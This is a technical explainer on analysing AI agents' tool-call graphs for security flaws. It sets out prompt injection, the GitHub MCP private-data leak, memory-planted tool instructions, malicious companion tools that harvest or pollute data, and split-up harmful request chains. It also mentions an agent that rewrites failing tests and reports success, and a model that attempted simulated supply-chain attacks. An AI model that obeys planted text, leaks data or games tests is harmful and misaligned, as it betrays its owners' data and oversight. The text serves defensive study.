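# Security analysis of tool-call graphs and recursion in AI agents

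## Tools, call chains and recursion in an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and reads the result of each. These actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with arguments, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending a message. The people who run agents mostly control them by permitting some calls and refusing others. But calls that a sensible administrator would permit individually can together leak private data, run an attacker's code or continue without limit.

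Security analysis of tool-call graphs treats the whole set of tools as one system. The analyst draws a graph of which calls can influence or start which others, looks for paths that end in harm, and checks that every cycle must stop. The methods come from program analysis, where engineers trace data through source code. Most of them are harder to apply to an agent because, unlike with an ordinary program, nobody writes down the order of its calls in advance.

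### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short formula: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the division of labour:

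1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The program runs the function.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until a reply arrives that asks for no tool, or until something else ends it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

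Step 4 matters most for security. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of each new one, so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and a sentence that entered at the third call is normally still in the prompt at the three-hundredth. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can take at once), Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. The original sentence may then disappear while its effect on the shorter version remains.

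*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally models a run as a sequence of steps Π = s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where each step sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩ holds the tool, its arguments and what it returned. The context Γᵢ contains all inputs, outputs and model reasoning text from before step i. The model picks each call based on Γᵢ, so any result can influence any later call. A run of ten calls has 45 pairs of an earlier result and a later call. An agent with one shared context lacks, by default, the separation that programmers rely on in conventional software, where a function cannot react to a value that never reaches it.

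### Tools from outside: MCP

Many agents get some of their tools from other people, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The MCP specification distinguishes between the host (the application that contains the model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (which supply tools, data and prompt templates). MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to a release post for the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

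Model Context Protocol (MCP) complicates security analysis in some ways. Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, so a tool-call graph that was complete at the start may later lack a node. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes some dependencies between calls easier to see because it removes protocol-level sessions. The protocol now advises a server that must remember something between calls to issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument, so the dependency appears in the arguments instead of the transport layer.

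### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result as a single sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming the attack after SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a database command. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) focused on attacks through material that an application retrieves by itself, which it called "indirect prompt injection", and demonstrated them on Bing Chat and on applications built for the test. The attacker needs no access to the agent and can inject text by publishing a web page or filing a bug report that the agent later reads.

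Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels, but language models have no such channels. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text), so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* reviews common remedies, such as detecting injection attempts and training models to rank instructions above data, and finds that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

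A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics in a file. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

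No access check failed, but the compiler had authority from both the system and the user and could not specify which of them it was acting for at a given moment. Hardy considered having the compiler inspect file names, but found no reliable rule because users had good reasons to write into other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output only through a reference the user already held, and an ordinary user held none to the billing file.

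An agent that reads a stranger's bug report while holding its owner's credentials is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is in one way more vulnerable, because the stranger can write a whole plan of tool calls in ordinary prose, while Hardy's user could supply only a file name.

### An example agent with seven tools

A source is a tool or input through which untrusted or private data enters the agent. A sink is a tool that can do harm, such as by running code or sending data out. A sink through which data can leave the system is an outbound tool. A carrier is a shared store, such as a file, database or memory, through which one call influences a later one. Cai and colleagues use "source" only for tools that may return an attacker's content. The definition here also covers private data, because private data must enter the agent before the agent can leak it.

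The example is a coding assistant that looks after a private repository with a public issue tracker.

| Tool | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| read_issue | Returns the text of a bug report, which anyone can file | Untrusted source |
| fetch_page | Requests a web address and returns the page | Untrusted source and outbound |
| read_file | Returns a file from the repository | Private source |
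| write_file | Creates or changes a file in the repository | Writes to a carrier |
| run_tests | Runs the repository's test suite | Sink: executes code in the repository |
| send_message | Sends text to a recipient named in the arguments | Outbound |
| ask_subagent | Starts a copy of the agent with the same tools | Starts an agent; brings in all the labels above |

The fetch_page tool can send data out as well as read it, because the agent must send the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data. Whoever runs the server can read that data in the logs. Several tools also share the repository, so text can pass from one to another through it. If the agent copies a passage from a stranger's bug report into a file, a later read_file call on that file returns the stranger's text, even though read_file is labelled only as a source of private data.

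Carriers can also persist after a run ends. In one test case that Cai and colleagues built, an agent stores a confidential forecast in its memory on day 1 and retrieves it in a new session on day 4 for a routine report. The new session begins with what looks like a legitimate retrieval, and its record does not show where the forecast came from.

### Traces, chains and graphs

Suppose a maintainer asks the assistant to fix a reported bug. It might call read_issue, then fetch_page for a link in the report, then read_file, write_file and run_tests. The tests fail, so it calls write_file and run_tests again, then send_message to report the repair. The record of these eight calls, with their arguments and results, is a trace.

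A chain is an ordered series of calls in which earlier results influence later calls. The address passed to fetch_page came from a link in the bug report, so the call that read the report and the call to fetch_page form a chain. It is harder to tell whether the fetched page also influenced the final message, because a trace records only order and values, and the analyst has to infer influence.

A trace records one actual run, while a tool-call graph covers the runs that could happen. Its nodes are tools or agents, and an edge shows that one can influence or start another. *AgentRaft* (2026) builds such a graph, G = (N, E), and contrasts it with the call graph of ordinary software engineering, which follows paths that a programmer has fixed in code. An agent's graph has to over-approximate, which means including every combination that makes sense, even though many will never occur. Taken literally,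 the shared context gives the seven-tool assistant an edge from every tool to every tool, including itself, for a total of 49. Such a graph is of little help, so analysts narrow it. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) starts from the sinks, works backwards to the tools that could feed them, and discards chains that no realistic task would produce. The remaining chains are still only possibilities. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) accordingly treats a dangerous operation found in an agent's code as a starting point for investigation rather than a confirmed vulnerability.

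Influence travels through data flow, which is which values reach which arguments, and through control flow, which is which calls happen and in what order. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the control flow, and data can change it only at branches the programmer put there. In an agent, the model produces the control flow from the same text that holds the data. Cai and colleagues give an example of each kind of influence. In the data-flow example, hidden text on a web page leads a research agent to work a patient's details into a memo in new wording, so the content reaches the sink even though no phrase matches the original. In the control-flow example, a poisoned search result makes an agent call a different tool from the one it would normally have used. To detect control-flow influence, they ask whether the call would still happen if neutral text replaced the search result.

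### Three forms of repetition

Repetition in an agent takes several forms, which stop for different reasons. The most common is the agent loop, in which the model calls tools repeatedly, for example alternating between write_file and run_tests, and everything accumulates in one context. In the basic version that Anthropic documents for tools on the developer's side, the loop has no counter and continues as long as the model's output includes tool calls. When the loop stops therefore depends on the model's output, which in turn depends on what the tools return.

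A workflow can also return to an earlier step. The developer's code fixes the stages, which might be to draft a patch, test it, and go back to drafting if the tests fail. An analyst can read the condition for going back, which is an advantage over the agent loop. But the condition may depend on a tool result, and if a test can never pass, the workflow will repeat indefinitely unless the code limits the number of attempts.

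True recursion begins when an agent starts another agent. The assistant's ask_subagent starts a copy that also has ask_subagent, so the copy can start another. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for sub-agents in its coding agent Claude Code, says that a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context and a task message written by the parent model, and returns a report. A variant called a fork inherits the parent's entire conversation. The fresh context only partly breaks the rule that any result can influence any later call, because untrusted text can still pass between the agents in the task message, in the report, or through a file that both use.

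Vendors set different limits on how deeply sub-agents can be nested. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation by default and doesn't limit their total number in a session. Codex allows one layer, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a higher setting can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out, where each agent starts several more. If every agent starts five sub-agents, one layer produces 5 and three layers produce 155 in total.

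### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the best-known rule for spotting a dangerous set of tools. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He named this combination the lethal trifecta, and the danger requires all three capabilities. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests that carried the private data out. He expects such sets to become common because MCP encourages users to mix tools from different origins, and no single vendor sees the resulting combination.

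The seven-tool assistant has the whole trifecta. read_file supplies private data, read_issue and fetch_page supply untrusted content, and fetch_page and send_message can each carry data out. Removing send_message would change little, since fetch_page can both bring in untrusted content and send data out. The trifecta rule also concerns only data theft. Untrusted text that passes through write_file into run_tests can run as hostile code even when no private data is involved, and an agent can start copies of itself endlessly without an outbound tool.

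### What token-level filters cannot see

Many products are marketed as stopping prompt injection by inspecting text. A token-level filter checks the text of a message or a single call without regard to the chain it belongs to. Claude Code has a modest filter of this kind, which scans each sub-agent's report before the main model reads it. The filter neutralises text that imitates the program's own markers and adds a warning line if the report mentions settings that switch off permission checks. Anthropic says the scan does not determine whether content is malicious and does not replace restrictions on what a sub-agent can reach.

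Filters are easy to add and catch crude attempts. Willison still distrusts commercial filters, because an attacker can rephrase without limit, and a product that claims to catch 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. Rewording also defeats output filters. Cai and colleagues point out that models routinely summarise and translate, and keyword matching misses content once the words have changed.

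The deeper problem, which better text recognition would not solve, is that the same call can be safe or harmful depending on what came before it. The run_tests tool is the clearest example. If it takes no arguments, every call to it is identical. The call is harmless after the assistant has written an honest patch, but it runs an attacker's code if the assistant has written a file that the attacker dictated through a bug report. A filter that examines only the call must treat both cases the same way, so it either lets the attacker's code run or stops the assistant from ever running tests. To distinguish the cases, a check needs information about where the file's contents came from and which calls put them there.

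## How permitted calls combine into an attack

In the run_tests example, a stranger turned a harmless call into a hostile one by filing a bug report. A harmful chain can start with text planted in the data, a malicious or altered tool, a malicious user, or the agent's own planning, with no attacker involved. An analyst who plans only for strangers will miss chains that start in other ways. The origin determines what the attacker controls, and therefore where a defence could intervene.

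| Origin | What the attacker controls | How it might look in the seven-tool assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in data | A passage that the agent will read | A bug report leads the assistant to read a private file and send it to a stranger |
| Malicious or altered tool | One tool's description, arguments and results | An eighth tool, which offers to tidy patches, receives private code whenever the assistant uses it |
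| Malicious user | The requests, and sometimes the conversation history | Someone with a stolen account asks for several small clean-ups that together overwrite the only copy of a file |
| The agent's own planning | Nothing, because there is no attacker | The tests keep failing, so the assistant rewrites the tests and reports a successful repair |

### Text planted in data: the GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-documented example of planted text, a demonstration against GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers connected the server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. The GitHub account they used held several private repositories and a public one with a simple Pacman game.

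Anyone can file an issue in a public GitHub repository, so the researchers filed one that contained a prompt injection. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes its opening, which reads like a well-meant suggestion that the project's author deserves more recognition. The attack then needed one ordinary request from the account's owner:

1. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository, and the agent fetches them. Reading issues is a normal use of the server. The stranger's text is now in the agent's context.
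2. The agent reads from the owner's private repositories. It acts with the owner's account, which has every right to read them. Private data now sits in the same context as the stranger's text.
3. The agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository and includes the private data. The account may open pull requests there, and anyone can read them.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

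GitHub's access check tests only whether the account is allowed to make each call, and it correctly permitted every call in the attack. The third call was harmful because the first call's result prompted the agent to make it and the second call's result supplied its contents. A server that checks each request separately cannot detect these connections. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch on its side.

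The owner could still have stopped the leak. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, and an attentive owner might have noticed a salary in a public pull request. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

Invariant Labs, which sells security scanners, reported one successful demonstration on accounts it had prepared and gave no success rate. The case shows that such an attack can succeed with trusted tools and a harmless request, but not how often it does. The seven-tool assistant could repeat the whole sequence with read_issue, read_file and send_message.

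### Instructions that wait in memory

Planted text can also outlast the session in which it arrives. Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and load the relevant ones for later tasks. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of these notes is an instruction about tools, which they call a memory control-flow attack. By their definition, the attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the instruction during a later, ordinary task and changes which tools it calls or in what order.

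The researchers took 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. The agent's standing instructions favoured the safe version, and the risky version's description included a warning that it was harmful. The researchers then used ordinary conversation to plant a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory. They erased the conversation before the next task, so the preference could carry over only through memory.

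The attack's outcome never occurred when the agents' memory was empty or held only harmless notes. With the planted note, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the framework and the model (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). Reversing a required order of steps, for example by making a transfer before the required audit, succeeded less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. The change in tool choice persisted for more than 30 rounds. Telling the agent to stop worked only briefly, because the note stayed in memory and the next retrieval brought the behaviour back.

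Some variations made the test more realistic. Adding 100 harmless notes barely reduced the effect, which stayed above 91% for every model. Summarising conversations before saving them reduced it more, because the instruction remained in the summary in only 61% to 64% of trials, although it worked in all of those.

Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that stores the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and tells the model that the rules take priority. In LangChain, this cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. In LlamaIndex, Claude still chose the risky tool in 58.3% of trials and Gemini in all of them. Typically, when the defence failed, the model had both the rule and the conflicting preference in its context and followed the preference.

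These rates are high partly because agents with memory are meant to follow stored preferences. A note that the user likes a certain tool is normal, and its wording may not reveal the attack. The experiment also let the attacker talk directly to the agent. It may be harder to get an agent to save an instruction it only read on a web page.

The seven-tool assistant has no memory tool, but its repository can serve as one. If the assistant keeps a file of project notes there and reads it before each task, one sentence copied from a bug report into that file could redirect its calls for months.

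### Tools that insert themselves into the work

An attacker who can supply a tool does not have to wait for the agent to read a particular bug report, because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which the tools' publishers write. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues exploited this in an attack they call Cross-Tool Harvesting and Polluting.

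The attacker writes a description that makes the malicious tool seem useful alongside a popular, legitimate one. An attacker can do this with any legitimate tool that needs its input in a specific format. For example, a financial news tool in both LangChain and LlamaIndex requires a company's stock ticker, not its name. The researchers added a tool described as converting names into tickers. Agents called it just before the news tool, even though the model, GPT-4o-mini, could convert the names correctly by itself. Other malicious tools were described as putting an input into an unusual format, checking a result for errors, or helping when a call failed.

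Reviewing the tool before installation may not help. Some frameworks let a tool load its description from a remote server when the agent starts, so the attacker can show reviewers a harmless description and replace it later. An analyst therefore has to consider that a tool may have changed since it was approved.

Once the malicious tool has a place in the sequence, it can do two things:

- **Harvesting** takes data from other tools. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, a tool may not read another tool's results directly. But the attacker can declare an argument for, say, the user's current address, and the model fills it in from its context. The data that the researchers identified as open to harvesting included medical search queries and the contents of documents.
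- **Polluting** changes what other tools receive or return. A companion that runs first can alter the honest tool's input, and one that runs afterwards can alter its result. One test tool raised reported stock prices by 10%. In another run, a request for Netflix's share price went out with Nike's ticker.

A hostile tool can also simply prolong a run to waste its owner's money.

Li, Cui and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to find out how many real tools were vulnerable to the attack. They collected 281 tools from the two frameworks and tested the 66 that they could set up and run. For each one, Chord used GPT-4o to generate malicious companion tools and gave a test agent five tasks with a companion meant to run before the target and five with one meant to run after it. The agent called a companion in the tests of 50 tools, about three quarters of those tested. Companions harvested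 data in the tests of 48 tools and polluted data in the tests of 45.

These counts required only one success in five rounds. Among the 50 affected tools, companions designed to run first had a median success rate of 100% at getting called in both frameworks. Polluting was less reliable, and only half of the affected tools reached two or more successes in five.

The study calls these 50 tools "vulnerable", which is slightly misleading because most have no bug for their developers to fix. The attacker must also first get the malicious companion tool into the agent's collection. Li, Cui and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers import tools in bundles and tools in public collections get little review, but they did not measure how often it happens.

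Better models may be easier to fool this way. When a companion tool was designed to run first, GPT-4o called it in 75.2% of attempts, the open model GPT-OSS 120B in 57.9%, and the smaller Llama-4-Scout in 25.9%. The researchers think a stronger model better understands why one tool would need the other. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama-4-Scout often failed because it wrote invalid tool calls.

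### A malicious user who divides the task

A malicious user, such as an insider or someone with a stolen account, can instruct the agent directly. Because the agent may refuse an openly harmful request, the user has a reason to divide the harm among several calls. *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. It cites a real precedent, an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, whose operators had divided their work into small tasks that looked innocent.

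In one example, the user first asks the agent to compress an important document to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, which is now a duplicate, and finally to clear out old compressed archives. Each request is routine on its own, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

An automated pipeline produced 483 such cases in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work:

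1. GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six calls in which only the last does harm.
2. GPT-4.1 runs each call in the simulated environment and repairs any that fail.
3. A second model writes an innocent-looking request for every call except the last. The requests, calls and results become a conversation history.
4. The agent under test receives this history as if it had already made the earlier calls. GPT-4.1, playing the user, then has up to three turns to obtain the last call.

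The eight tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. On average, 80.0% of the attacks succeeded on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. The final attack success rate was above 90% for seven models. It was 77.8% for Magistral Small, mostly because that model lacked the skill to finish some tasks.

The individual messages seldom revealed the attack. A judge, again GPT-4.1, rated the attacker's final-turn message as harmful in an average of 0.2% of cases, and the agents recognised malicious intent and refused in 1.2%. Since GPT-4.1 had also planned the chains, an independent judge might have been stricter, but the gap between 0.2% and 91.2% is too wide for a somewhat stricter judge to change the conclusion.

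Chaining explains only part of the 91.2% success rate. For 390 of the cases, the researchers removed the history and pursued the same final goal with a single message. This succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, so the history added about 22 percentage points. The agents also never made the earlier calls themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would have refused any of them. Li, He and colleagues defend this design by arguing that an attacker who controls an account could also forge a history.

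The attacker also started with full knowledge of the tools and the data behind them. In a smaller test with real MCP servers, the attacker knew only how to call the tools. There, 35.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded with a prepared chain, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised. An outsider attacking a real system would probably have success rates closer to these. The results include no models released in 2026, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

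The researchers also tried defences that only add text to the agent's standing instructions. Their best prompt on the first turn tells the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call, given the whole conversation, before making it. Another asks the agent to summarise the user's overall intent. Spotlighting, an older technique, marks text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. ToolShield adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1.

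| Defence | First turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Summary of the user's intent | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The harm-benefit prompt cut the first-turn attack success rate by 28.8 percentage points, but most of that reduction had disappeared by the third turn, after the simulated attacker had adjusted to the refusals. The prompt was also less effective on three other models, where 70.6% to 78.1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn. ToolShield withstood repeated attempts better, though more than three quarters of the attacks still succeeded.

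### Harm without an attacker

The document could be lost even if everyone acted in good faith. One employee could ask for the compression, another could remove the duplicate and a third could clear the archives. An agent can also assemble a harmful chain of calls while pursuing a goal its user set. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations in which its model GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others depend on).

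Any analysis that traces hostile text will miss chains of this kind, because they contain none. For example, an assistant that rewrites a failing test so that it passes may have handled only text from its owner or its own reasoning. The analyst can still find the danger by asking which effects the available tools could produce together, regardless of who or what starts the chain.

### The evidence on token-level filters

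A token-level filter works only if the text it checks contains something suspicious, and the experiments suggest that attackers often don't have to include anything suspicious. In the STAC cases, a filter as good as the GPT-4.1 judge would have flagged well under 1% of the attacker's messages.

Direct tests of filters are scarcer. Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the GitHub attack, but gives no figures. Li, Cui and colleagues placed a detector trained to recognise prompt injection between the tools and the model, then repeated their attacks on ten tools. When the malicious companion tool was designed to run first, the detector changed the rate at which agents called that tool from 77.8% to 76.9%, and the harvesting rate from 49.4% to 50.0%. Spotlighting lowered the call rate to 60.5%, but the harvesting rate rose to 59.0%. With ten tools and five attempts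 at each, small differences like these mean little.

The detector looks for out-of-place instructions, but the companion returned the sort of data that a helpful tool would return. To detect that a stock price was 10% too high, the detector would have needed the original price from the previous call.

The STAC results suggest that reading the entire conversation is not enough for a filter to stop these attacks, at least when a language model makes the judgement. The harm-benefit prompt and the summary prompt both directed the model to the full history, but by the third turn about 87% of attacks succeeded against each. Li, He and colleagues did not test separate monitors that inspect logs or compare the state of the system before and after a call, so their results do not show whether code outside the model would do better.

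Attackers can also study a filter and adjust to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that such adaptive attacks can defeat most of the published defences it examined. In an apparent exception from STAC, the simulated attacker's success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when Li, He and colleagues gave it the exact text of the defence prompt. The informed attacker had abandoned the natural flow of the conversation for contrived excuses, such as calling the request hypothetical, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The drop probably reflects the attacking model's tactics more than the strength of the prompt, since the same prompt was less effective against an attacker that had never read it.

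In its guidance for WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to agents in the browser, Chrome for Developers (2026) similarly states that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model because language models are probabilistic. It still recommends classifiers that scan for injected instructions and a second model that checks whether each planned call fits the user's request. But it treats both as probabilistic and adds fixed limits around them, such as restricting which websites the agent may interact with.

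A rule that compares tool calls can stop attacks that can't be detected from the text alone. For the GitHub case, Invariant Labs proposed allowing an agent to access only one repository per session. The rule compares the repository named in each call with the one named in an earlier call. It would have blocked the agent's first attempt to read a private repository, however innocently the attacker had worded the issue. It would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories.

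## Drawing the graph of an agent's tools

Invariant Labs could write its one-repository rule because it already knew which two calls made the leak possible. An analyst who wants to find such pairs before an attacker does has to work them out from the agent's tools. Drawing the tool-call graph takes four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including tools that register only while the agent is running.
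2. Label each tool as a source, a sink, an outbound tool or a tool that uses a carrier. One tool can have several labels.
3. Draw an edge wherever one tool can influence another.
4. Mark the guards, which are checks that can block or restrict a call, and the trust boundaries, which are the points where outside content reaches something the owner relies on.

### Listing and labelling the tools

An agent's source code may not contain all of its tools. An MCP server can add a tool in the middle of a conversation, and a sub-agent may have tools that its parent lacks. An analyst can get a more reliable list by logging the tool descriptions that the running program sends to the model, because the program has to send a tool's description before the model can call it. The analyst can also see from the log when the list changes.

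The right labels depend on the harm being analyzed. *AgentRaft* looks for agents that pass on more personal data than a task needs. Its researchers labelled the 121 functions of four test agents by hand and found 60 sources, which return a user's information, and 24 sinks, which send data to third parties. A tool that returns only a stranger's web page is not a source by that definition, so an analysis that also covers hostile code needs a second kind of source label.

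Software can do part of the labelling. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence against prompt injection, uses the tools' descriptions to determine whether each argument holds data or only refers to it. For references, it also determines whether the tool reads or writes the data they refer to. In write_file, for example, the content is data and the path is a reference to the file that the tool writes.

This approach is weak because the publisher who writes the description may be the attacker. The malicious stock-ticker converter, for instance, would get a harmless label. If a tool runs on someone else's server, it is safer to start with two labels regardless of its description: untrusted source, because the server controls the result, and outbound, because the server receives the arguments.

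### Direct and indirect edges

A direct edge connects two tools when the result of one fits an argument of the other. The fit can be partial, as when a search result contains a web address that a download tool accepts. An indirect edge connects two tools when one stores something that the other later reads or executes. *ChainFuzzer*, which uses this distinction, lists files, database records, search indexes and caches as common forms of this storage.

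Drawing the edges for the seven-tool assistant requires a few assumptions. The run_tests tool takes no arguments. The write_file and send_message tools return only a confirmation, while the other five return text that could contain an issue number, a web address, a file path or anything else an argument accepts. Three tools can change the repository: write_file, run_tests (because test code can create files) and ask_subagent (because the copy has write_file). Three can read or execute its contents: read_file, run_tests and ask_subagent.

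In the table, each row is an earlier call and each column is a later one. D marks a direct edge and I marks an indirect one.

| Earlier call | read_issue | fetch_page | read_file | write_file | run_tests | send_message | ask_subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_issue | D | D | D | D | – | D | D |
| fetch_page | D | D | D | D | – | D | D |
| read_file | D | D | D | D | – | D | D |
| write_file | – | – | I | – | I | – | I |
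| run_tests | D | D | D, I | D | I | D | D, I |
| send_message | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ask_subagent | D | D | D, I | D | I | D | D, I |

An attacker's code would execute during a test run, but the run_tests column has no direct edges. The hostile text reaches run_tests through a direct edge from read_issue to write_file and then an indirect edge from write_file to run_tests. An analyst who drew only direct edges would conclude that no other tool could affect a test run.

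### Three ways to obtain the edges

The table came from matching what tools return with what other tools accept. An analyst could instead assume that every tool reaches every other, or record what the agent does in actual runs. The three methods give very different graphs for the assistant.

| Method | Connected pairs of tools, out of 49 | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every tool reaches every other | 49 | Includes many connections that never occur |
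| Match interfaces and code | 35 | Includes connections that fit but never occur |
| Record the trace of one bug repair | At most 18 | Misses whatever that run did not do |

Assuming that every possible edge exists is crude, but it is the only one of the three methods that fully accounts for control flow. The table of direct and indirect edges covers only data flow. It has no edge from read_issue to run_tests, yet a bug report can still lead the model to run the tests when it suits the attacker.

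*AgentRaft* narrows the graph by matching tools in two steps. It first compares data types and keeps a pair of tools if the output type of one equals, contains, is part of or can convert to the input type of the other. A language model then reads the tools' descriptions and removes pairs that make no sense together. The four test agents had 3,005 possible ordered pairs, counting each tool paired with itself. AgentRaft drew 312 edges, of which 301 were correct, a precision of 96.47%, and it missed 20 real ones. *ChainFuzzer* reports almost the same precision for its edges, 96.49%.

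Matching misses some edges as well as adding false ones. AgentRaft typically missed edges because the tools' documentation did not mention a dependency or data format.

The language-model filter is riskier than these figures suggest. *AgentRaft* cites reading an email and then reading a file as a pair with matching types but unrelated functions. That is fair for an honest task, but an attacker's email can name a file and ask the agent to open it, just as a bug report can lead the seven-tool assistant to call read_file. The filter does little harm in *AgentRaft* because the paper studies accidental over-sharing. An analyst worried about prompt injection should use the filter only to decide which edges to examine first, and keep the edges it rejects in the graph.

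Once it has a graph, AgentRaft follows every path without cycles from a source to a sink. (Graphs built to find endless loops have to keep the cycles.) This gave 608 chains, and the researchers generated about five test requests for each, 3,035 in total, to make an agent running GPT-5.1 carry them out. The agent followed the intended chain for 93.74% of the requests, which is good evidence that most of the edges were usable. In 347 of the chains (57%), it sent out data that the task did not require. For example, an agent asked to send an auditor a payment date might also send the card number. The 57% figure is less certain than the edge counts, because a panel of three language models judged which data each task needed, and the researchers had assembled the four agents themselves.

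Traces have the opposite problem, because they can omit tool sequences that are possible but haven't occurred. The assistant's eight-call bug repair, for example, contains 18 different pairs of an earlier and a later tool. It has no pair from read_file to fetch_page, because the assistant fetched its only page before it opened any file. That pair is one of the assistant's two most direct routes for a leak. It might be absent from the traces of a thousand similar repairs, but a hostile bug report could still cause the assistant to make those calls.

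A trace can also suggest influence where none exists. Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios to test whether tools can distinguish real influence from apparent influence. The attacker's content reaches or influences a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the rest. In some scenarios, the content passes from one session or agent to another, which a trace of a single run would not capture.

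### Edges hidden in framework code

Matching code is harder than matching interfaces, because many developers build agents with a framework and never write the calls that connect the parts. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of about 25 lines of code. A research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email if a person approves. Both agents share a stored session. No line of the program passes a search result to the email tool. The framework connects the two when the program runs, so an analyser that only follows function calls and variables misses the connection.

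AgentFlow is a static analyser, which means that it examines a program's code without running it. It recovers these connections with a catalogue of 143 constructs from five frameworks, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and the edges that each construct implies. These are the main ones in the example:

| What the developer writes | What AgentFlow draws |
|---|---|
| A decorator (a marker above a function) that registers the function as a tool | A node for the tool |
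| A constructor that creates an agent with a prompt and a list of tools | Edges from the prompt to the agent, from the agent to each tool, and from each tool's result back to the agent |
| A handoff declaration | An edge from one agent to the other, for both control and data |
| A session object that both agents use | An indirect edge: agent → session → agent |
| A setting that requires approval | A guard between the agent and the tool |

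AgentFlow also has to resolve names to apply the catalogue. For example, if an agent's tool list contains the variable send_email, AgentFlow traces that variable back to the line that defined the tool and its approval setting.

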